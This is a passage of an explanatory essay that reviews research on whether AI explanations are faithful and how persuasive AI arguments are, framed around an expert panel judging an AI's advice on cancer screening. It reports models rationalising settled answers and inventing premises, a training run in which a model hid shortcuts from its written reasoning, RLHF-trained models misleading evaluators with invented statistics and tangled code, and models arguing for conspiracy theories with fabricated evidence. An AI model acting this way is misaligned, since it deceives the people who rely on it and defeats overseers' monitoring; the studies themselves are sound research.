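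Mirtaheri and Belkin's most effective hint was a chat in which the model appeared to have already given the hinted answer, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. Users create much the same situation whenever they get an answer and then ask for the reasons. Hints also changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. Advice about a screening programme leaves more room for judgement than algebra does, so hints may influence it more, though the study tested only multiple-choice questions.

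A probe that predicts the answer might be picking up something that merely accompanies it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, therefore tested whether the early signal affects the final answer. They gave five small models yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model and task, they averaged the activations just before traces ending in "yes" and subtracted the average for traces ending in "no" to get a "yes" direction. How far a new question's activations pointed in that direction predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9 on most tasks, on the same scale as Mirtaheri and Belkin's percentages.

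The exception was logical deduction, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. This was also the task where traces helped most. Writing a trace raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on spotting anachronisms. So these models seem to have worked out the answer while writing the trace when they needed one, and otherwise to have settled on an answer early.

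Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations along the "yes" or "no" direction while the model was writing. This often reversed a correct answer, much more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. The models also wrote reasons to match the new answers. On one sports question, a model had stated a true premise before the push. After a push towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

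An early answer isn't always final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with one containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. When they steered a reasoning model, its answers rarely changed, so the causal result may not hold for the kind of model that experts now use.

Asking a model to put its answer aside and think again may not prevent rationalisation. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They had a model write a reasoning trace for an answer it could already see, and measured its dependence on the answer by how much more confidently it chose each word than it would have without the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of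 words the trace shared with the answer, but increased this dependence. Peng and colleagues compare the model to a person who is told not to think of something and has to keep it in mind to avoid it. A panel that wants fresh reasoning would do better to start a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier answer.

### Whether explanations predict the model's behaviour

Experiments built to catch unfaithful explanations don't show how informative explanations are the rest of the time. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says a patient probably has heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise identical patient.

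Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets and explained its answers. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They paired each question with a counterfactual, a similar case from the same data that differed in at most two features, for a total of 7,000 pairs. Another AI model, the predictor, was given the first question and its answer, and predicted how the tested model would answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. Five different models acted as predictors.

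The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictors on average.

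Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, so for the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, they estimate that the best possible gain was 77.8%, while the actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of that model's shortfall.

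These results support treating explanations as evidence about the model. If the reasons models give were unrelated to how they decide, reading them would not improve predictions about new cases. A statement that age mattered must therefore be more probable when age did matter than when it didn't, so its likelihood ratio is above 1. The cancer panel could run a version of this test without access to the AI's activations. If the AI says 12 overtreated patients outweigh 2 prevented deaths, the panel can ask the same question with 1 overtreated patient instead of 12. If the advice stays the same, overtreatment probably wasn't the deciding factor.

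A predictor might benefit from any plausible explanation, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
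| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma 3 models wrote no reasoning traces, so their advantage can't have come from rereading one. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of their usefulness came from reasoning that another model could supply from the question and answer alone.

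Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened with 5.8% of explanations from Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% from Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% from GPT-5.2 and 15.1% from the smallest Qwen model. In one case, a trolley problem, GPT-5.2 dropped its stated principle when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. The low gain on moral dilemmas is discouraging for the panel, whose dispute with the AI is partly about how to weigh deaths against overtreatment.

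The results are averages over simple cases with a few features, in a setting where the models had no obvious reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in that setting relates to faithfulness when a model has a reason to conceal something.

### When a model needs its trace

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defends traces on different grounds. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) acknowledges that traces don't record every step behind an answer, but says that most safety analysis may not need them to. It treats a trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks requiring planning or memory. If the model can't do a task without the scratchpad, it has to write its work there, where others can read it.

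METR tested this with clues to questions that the models could not otherwise answer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. A hint that a professor favours option A takes no working out, so a model can follow it without mentioning it. A reader commenting on Chen and colleagues' results similarly objected that their paper exposed unfaithfulness where the hidden reasoning was easy.

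*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated this kind of test on eleven models, with clues that required multiplying large numbers, solving logic puzzles or decoding in several stages. Whether a model needed its trace to use a clue depended on the model as well as the task. Most of the models could solve the logic puzzles without a trace, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B needed one at some levels of difficulty. The models also tended to write out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, unless they were told to conceal it.

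This defence works best for complicated reasoning, such as a plan to deceive someone over many steps. It helps much less with the influences that a cancer panel should worry about most, such as a leaning towards the answer the user seems to want or a habit of giving extra weight to harms that doctors cause, because these need no complicated reasoning. Models also probably need a trace for fewer tasks as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without a trace, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

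Training can also make a trace less informative. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, signs of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

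In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the penalised model. Anyone who judged the penalised model by its reasoning traces would have thought it was improving. Explanations written for users are more prone to this problem than traces, because developers train models to write answers that people approve of.

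### People rationalise too

The panel's own oncologists may not know what produced their judgements either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it could have had an effect.

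The stocking experiment is structured much like a hint experiment, with the position of the stockings as the hint. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their choices are often working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than observing their own thinking. Part of their evidence was that observers who had only heard a situation described often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. By that standard, the models in Mayne and colleagues' study did slightly better than Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, because the models' explanations of themselves were a few points better than an outsider's.

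It would be unfair to dismiss an AI's reasons as possible rationalisations while accepting a radiologist's at face value. Institutions don't rely on experts' accounts of their own thinking in any case. A medical journal asks authors to disclose their data and conflicts of interest, but not to prove that they formed their opinion after seeing the data.

The comparison doesn't make AI explanations equivalent to human ones, because people have a lifetime's experience of what sways other people. A panel member who hears a radiologist defend mammography can guess that professional loyalty plays a part, even if the radiologist never mentions it. Few people have comparable intuitions about a model that changes its answer because of a stray tag in the prompt, one of the hints in Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests.

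On the other hand, an AI is much easier to test than a human expert. A panel can ask a model the same question a hundred times in an afternoon with one detail changed, starting a new conversation for each run, whereas an oncologist would remember having already answered. The results may be a more reliable guide to why the model answered as it did than the oncologist's sincere account is to their own reasons.

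### How unfaithfulness affects the argument

If the panel discovers that the AI had decided to recommend ending the programme before it wrote any reasons, the panel can no longer assume that rebutting those reasons would change the AI's advice, or that the AI gives overtreatment as much weight as its explanation suggests. The discovery does not affect whether the argument is sound.

The discovery does matter for premises the panel has to take on trust. The steered models in Cox and colleagues' experiments sometimes invented facts to support an answer, and invented facts can help defend a conclusion that is already settled. But the researchers had steered those models towards wrong answers, which no sound argument can support. A model that rationalises a right answer can do so with true premises. Rationalising is therefore a reason to check the premises, but it doesn't prove that any of them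 is false.

An AI that starts from its conclusion is also in the position of Yudkowsky's clever arguer, since it might have argued just as fluently for keeping the programme if it had started from that conclusion. In that case, the panel should give the AI's explanation about as much credit as a lawyer's brief and look up the sources.

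## What makes AI arguments persuasive, and whether truth gives them an advantage

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers give the AI a conclusion and tell it to win people over, so the results show how well it can argue for a position it didn't choose. The cancer panel could learn a lot from being convinced if people found the AI's arguments far more convincing for true positions than for false ones, but it would learn nothing if truth made no difference.

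### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

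The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

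| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap a little, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the best individual human was about 4 points behind the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

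Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a panel that votes the same day it reads the AI's case would decide before the effect had time to fade.

### The volume of claims

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of fact-checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People also rated its arguments as much weaker and reported learning much less, while their ratings of how well it understood them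 fell by only about half as much.

Slowing the AI down changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so this test can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Better evidence comes from a comparison of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, in which the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and the groups differed in other ways too, but the pattern held among the humans alone and among the AI systems alone.

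Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why arguments with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or it may take only one claim that happens to appeal to a particular reader, and an AI that makes 37 claims has 37 chances to make one that does, much like the AI that chose among 20 drafts.

None of these explanations requires the claims to be true. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. This is understandable, since checking 37 claims at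 five minutes each would take about three hours.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

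They also used a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the AI generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This is close to a working version of the best-of-20 calculation. It increased the effect of open-source models by 2.3 points but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 points, possibly because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

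Automated fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims by the models as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive reply at each turn also made the open-source models slightly less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%.

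The false claims were probably a by-product of the push for more information. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims added no persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. So being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more facts may run short of good ones without its listeners noticing. For the cancer panel, this means that each statistic in a case packed with them may deserve less trust than a statistic in a sparse case.

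### Training on human approval

Most developers train their models on human approval, though few train them to win political arguments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model could learn to produce more of them.

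*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. Human evaluators had 3 minutes to judge whether each story answer was right and 10 minutes to judge each program. Both tasks had known answers, so Wen and colleagues could count how often the evaluators accepted a wrong one.

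| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of arguments about the stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models were barely more accurate than before. This may well be the feedback experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites.

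The evaluators' comments helped to show what had changed. Before RLHF, the story model's errors were often easy to spot because it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with selected passages or invented statistics. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics" supporting it. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators thought to run. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

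Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

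They reran only one of the three set-ups, without the human evaluators, so they haven't shown that the repaired training would leave people's judgement unharmed. When they used the newer model and kept the cuts, it learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as it had with the original model. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. The original paper doesn't mention this choice.

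The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can find the right answer, since training can then reward only what sounds right. This reading fits Wen and colleagues' finding that models trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often. The cancer panel's question resembles the faulty set-up in that nobody can give a model feedback on whether ending a screening programme was right, so any training on such questions has to rely on what the graders found convincing. It is not yet known whether this has the same effect on large modern models.

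### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

To find out whether truth makes an AI's arguments more persuasive, researchers need an AI to argue both sides of questions where one side is clearly wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

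The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed by the researchers. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger on average, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. They also reported learning more from these arguments, and their trust in AI increased more.

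The ratings may partly reflect that people had chosen theories they found half-believable, so an AI that argued in favour was agreeing with them. The ratings also depend on the model. When Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the AI argued its assigned side, the AI's overall rating was somewhat higher when it argued against the theory. Still, in the first experiment, an expert who judged truth by how strong an argument seemed would have been slightly misled on average.

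The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with its safeguards in place, and the results were much the same. The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
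| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that mostly argued for the theory as instructed, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief in it the most. That fits the earlier sign that the persuasion doesn't come from lies, although three models are too few to prove it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and its participants ended up believing the theory less.

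Whether a model agrees to argue for a claim can therefore be evidence about that claim. If each model always agreed to argue for true claims, an argument from GPT-5.2 would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.7 (1 divided by 0.214) in favour of the claim, and one from Claude Opus 4.6 a ratio of about 1.03. Readers who can't tell good arguments from bad ones would do better to find out how often a model argues for false claims. But these figures come from well-known conspiracy theories, which models can recognise as false. A model that disagrees with a cancer panel may have the facts wrong without recognising it, and a refusal to promote known falsehoods wouldn't stop it from arguing for its mistake.

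### Misleading with true facts

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its case for the theories fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% in the second experiment. This instruction gave truth a clear advantage. Arguing for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, while arguing against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

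Part of the improvement came from the about 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in the second experiment.

Yudkowsky's story of the clever arguer describes someone who could leave out facts but couldn't lie. This result suggests that an arguer who gives up nearly all falsehoods loses only about a third of their power to persuade lay readers. Even in the experiments without the truth instruction, the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not far below the averages.

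Costello and colleagues use the term *paltering* for creating a false impression with true statements. An AI can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that would make them look ordinary, or place two true statements side by side so that readers infer a connection. Accurately citing one screening trial while ignoring four that found something different would also count.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is probably a bigger problem for experts than invention is. A cancer specialist has a good chance of spotting a made-up trial in her own field, and she can look up any trial she doesn't recognise. But she can spot a misleading selection of real trials only if she knows what was left out.

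### Where truth does have an advantage

The average changes in belief hide a difference in how far individual people moved. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts, as if people had concluded that it might have some truth to it.

A very large change of mind was about 2.3 times as likely when the AI had the better case. If the same ratio applied to the specialist who gives the AI a 20% chance of being right, an argument that changed her mind that much should raise that chance to about 36%. But nearly all the theories were false, so the true side was almost always arguing against a theory. The experiment can't rule out that people find it easier to abandon a belief than to adopt one, regardless of whether the belief is true.

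Corrections also favoured the truth. In the first experiment, after the AI had argued for a theory, participants were told in a second conversation that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, participants also had a further conversation after the AI had argued against a theory, and the drop in belief persisted. However, these corrections came immediately and from a source that could already identify the false claims, whereas a panel judging a disagreement between an AI and experts has no such source.

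People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people who would publish a supportive post by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theories raised that share by at most 9 points, even with models that had changed private beliefs by about 20 points. Perhaps people apply a higher standard to what they sign. If so, a panel might learn something by asking each member to write a signed justification before voting, but no one has tested this on panels.

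*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) examined why arguments against conspiracy theories work by removing one element at a time from AI conversations with people who believed a conspiracy theory. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. Having the AI inform people without trying to persuade them made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument; belief then fell by 3.8 points.

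This is encouraging because it suggests that people respond to reasons more than to charm. But the AI without facts also correctly argued that the theory was false, and being right did little to make it persuasive without evidence. Readers respond to what looks like evidence, which favors the truth when there is more evidence for it and the AI arguing against it can't invent any.

In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to be brief halved its words and cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, yet its persuasive effect did not shrink. This may still be consistent with the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, cutting the claims from 37 to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, as their analysis assumed, a cut from 26 to 18 should reduce the effect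 by only about 1.5 points. That is too small for *Just the Facts* to have detected reliably, since its threshold was 6 or 7 points. It remains possible, as Costello and colleagues suggest, that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount.

### From conversations to rationales

Persuasion in a paid experiment may not carry over to ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in their daily lives. For some, it covertly argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used a normal version of the chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic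 income, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a proposal to pay $1,500 a month, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert version failed partly because it had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic. Those who did saw a median of 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants who gave the chatbot the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even with so little persuasion, people rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

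An expert's situation when she reads an AI's rationale is much closer to the open conversation. She raised the question herself, the text deals only with that question, and she knows that it argues for a conclusion. A panel that has asked an AI for its case against screening therefore shouldn't take comfort from the low figure for covert persuasion, although that figure is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into travel advice.

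Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them may not protect readers much either. In one version of the *Just the Facts* conversations, the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, and the difference was well within chance.

Most of these experiments used conversations, whereas a rationale is usually a single text. The single texts that researchers have tested keep most of the effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a 200-word message had about two-thirds to 70% of the effect of a conversation with the same model. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that the AI tailored to the person's own reasons for believing kept about 79%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 101%. For a panel that asks follow-up questions, the effect is probably closer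 to that of a full conversation.

Written rationales can sway people even on common-sense questions, where everyone has some competence. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI rationales changed people's ratings of how plausible the answers to such questions were. The researchers chose GPT-4o from several models because people found its rationales the most convincing, so the result is for an unusually persuasive model.

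These experiments differ most from the cancer panel in who judged the arguments. The participants were members of the public who considered political positions, conspiracy theories or everyday questions, mostly for a small payment and with nothing at stake. There is slight evidence that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. More educated participants in the conspiracy experiments were also modestly harder to persuade. But someone who knows more than average about immigration policy has far less expertise than someone who has spent a career on cancer screening, and none of these experiments asked specialists to judge an argument in their own field.

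## How readers who cannot check the answer respond to explanations

A cancer specialist can judge most of what an AI writes about tumours. But if the AI's case for ending a screening programme depends on a statistical model of health-service costs, she is much like a member of the public, able to follow the explanation but not to tell whether the model is any good. Experts who disagree with an AI can easily end up in this position, because an AI can draw on several fields in one argument and few experts know them all.

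The persuasion experiments measured how far opinions moved. To test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers choose questions with known answers and make sure that the AI gets many of them wrong, often about half. If the AI were right 95% of the time, participants could score 95% by accepting every answer without reading it. Participants see the AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and accept or reject it. The researchers count accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers separately.

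The leading models do far better than 50% on most exam questions. But an AI that is right 95% of the time overall could be right much less often on the questions where it contradicts most experts. These experiments may therefore be closer to the panel's situation than to everyday use of AI.

### Five ways to present the same answers

Palod and colleagues recruited people who had finished high school and so knew some science, but could rarely solve problems from an engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc rationale for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

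The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a reader's acceptance, which is the first rate divided by the second.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
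| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Other figures in the paper imply slightly different rates, such as 76% and 53% for the full trace, but the ratios barely change.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The one-sided rationale raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The figures for the trace don't support this. The conclusion fits the one-sided rationale better, but acceptance still rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

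But all of these ratios are low. The people who read the traces rejected 25% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. If the specialist gave the AI a 20% chance of being right and was as discerning as those readers, being convinced should raise her estimate only to about 26%. Not being convinced would be slightly stronger evidence and should lower it to about 12%.

In Palod and colleagues' figures, both the two-sided text and the summaries led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summaries did so by smaller margins. Palod and colleagues nevertheless favour the two-sided text and describe it as the only kind of explanation that did both. People made the correct judgement 60.4% of the time with either the two-sided text or the full trace. Those who read the two-sided text accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers than those who read the trace, but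 also 7 points fewer right ones. So the two-sided text seems to have made readers more cautious than the trace did, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A panel might still prefer it if wrongly ending a screening programme would be worse than wrongly keeping one.

The groups were too small to rank the formats with confidence. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so two groups could easily differ by 10 points by chance. The uncertainty is even greater because each person made several of the judgements. The main evidence for the two-sided text is the drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%, which chance could easily explain.

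Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales, which a different model had written, and for 56.5% of R1's own traces. The published percentages imply that participants accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, compared with 53% and 22% when they found it unhelpful.

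Feeling that they understand the AI may stop people from looking for mistakes. But participants rated each explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Either way, readers who felt they understood how R1 had reached its answer could barely tell whether that answer was right.

### More persuasive, longer and more confident explanations

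If explanations help readers by giving them better reasons, making the same explanation more persuasive should have little effect on their accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a short table of facts about a student or an adult, and predicted whether the student would pass a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

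None of the explanations made people detectably more or less accurate than they were with the prediction alone. But the neutral explanation made them follow the AI more often, and the persuasive one probably did too. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language suspicious. Marusich and colleagues also found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, but they hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

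Participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, but 20 rounds of this feedback did not make the explanations useful. The explanations may have had little to add, because participants already had every fact that the AI had, and a student's absences and weekly study time do not settle whether the student will pass. The AI's explanation could point to the absences, but studying it would not show whether they mattered in that student's case, and explanations of policy forecasts have the same problem.

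A longer explanation also makes people more confident in an AI's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were right. Longer explanations raised these estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the AI was.

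With ordinary explanations, readers rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers did much better, at 75% to 78%. So the models contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations mostly failed to convey it.

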